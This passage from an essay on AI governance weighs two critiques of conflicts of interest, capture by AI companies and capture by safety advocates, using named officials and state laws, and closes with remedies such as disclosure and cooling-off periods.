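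The second set of critics, which includes David Sacks, thinks safety advocates are using fear of AI to gain control over it. Some of them also object to the non-profits that select and fund AI fellows for government offices. In their view, people who share the same unusual beliefs about AI take government jobs, write rules that only rich companies can afford to follow, and then move to the companies or charities that asked for the rules.

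Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US AI Safety Institute, later joined Anthropic, whose models the institute had arranged to test. One critic could cite her move as a case of a company hiring its former examiner, and another as a case of a safety official joining a company that campaigns for safety rules.

Both are right that a small group of people moves between these organisations, and that its members tend to share assumptions. The evidence that companies get what they want is somewhat stronger than the evidence that safety advocates do. Governors in California and New York removed the provisions that large developers disliked most, and Congress has passed nothing that binds those developers. Safety advocates have gained little from the US government, which makes it doubtful that they have captured it. The claim that their rules protect big companies from small rivals fits the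 state laws badly, because both laws put their most extensive duties on large developers. It fits some proposals better, such as a licence that every developer would need before training a model.

Neither set of critics has an easy remedy. Selling shares, as Ian Hogarth did, removes a financial interest but leaves friendships and beliefs in place. With waivers like those Sacks received, the public has to trust the White House's judgement. If the government excludes everyone from a disfavoured company, as seems to have happened to Collin Burns, it loses people who know how the models work. US law already requires executive branch officials to step aside from matters affecting a company with which they are negotiating a job, but officials can have such a job in mind a year before they negotiate for it.

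People entering government from an AI company or a safety group can still give colleagues some way to judge them. They can disclose who has paid them and decide in advance how long they will wait before working for a company they have overseen. Over time, the most convincing evidence is a record of giving advice that their former employer or funder disliked.
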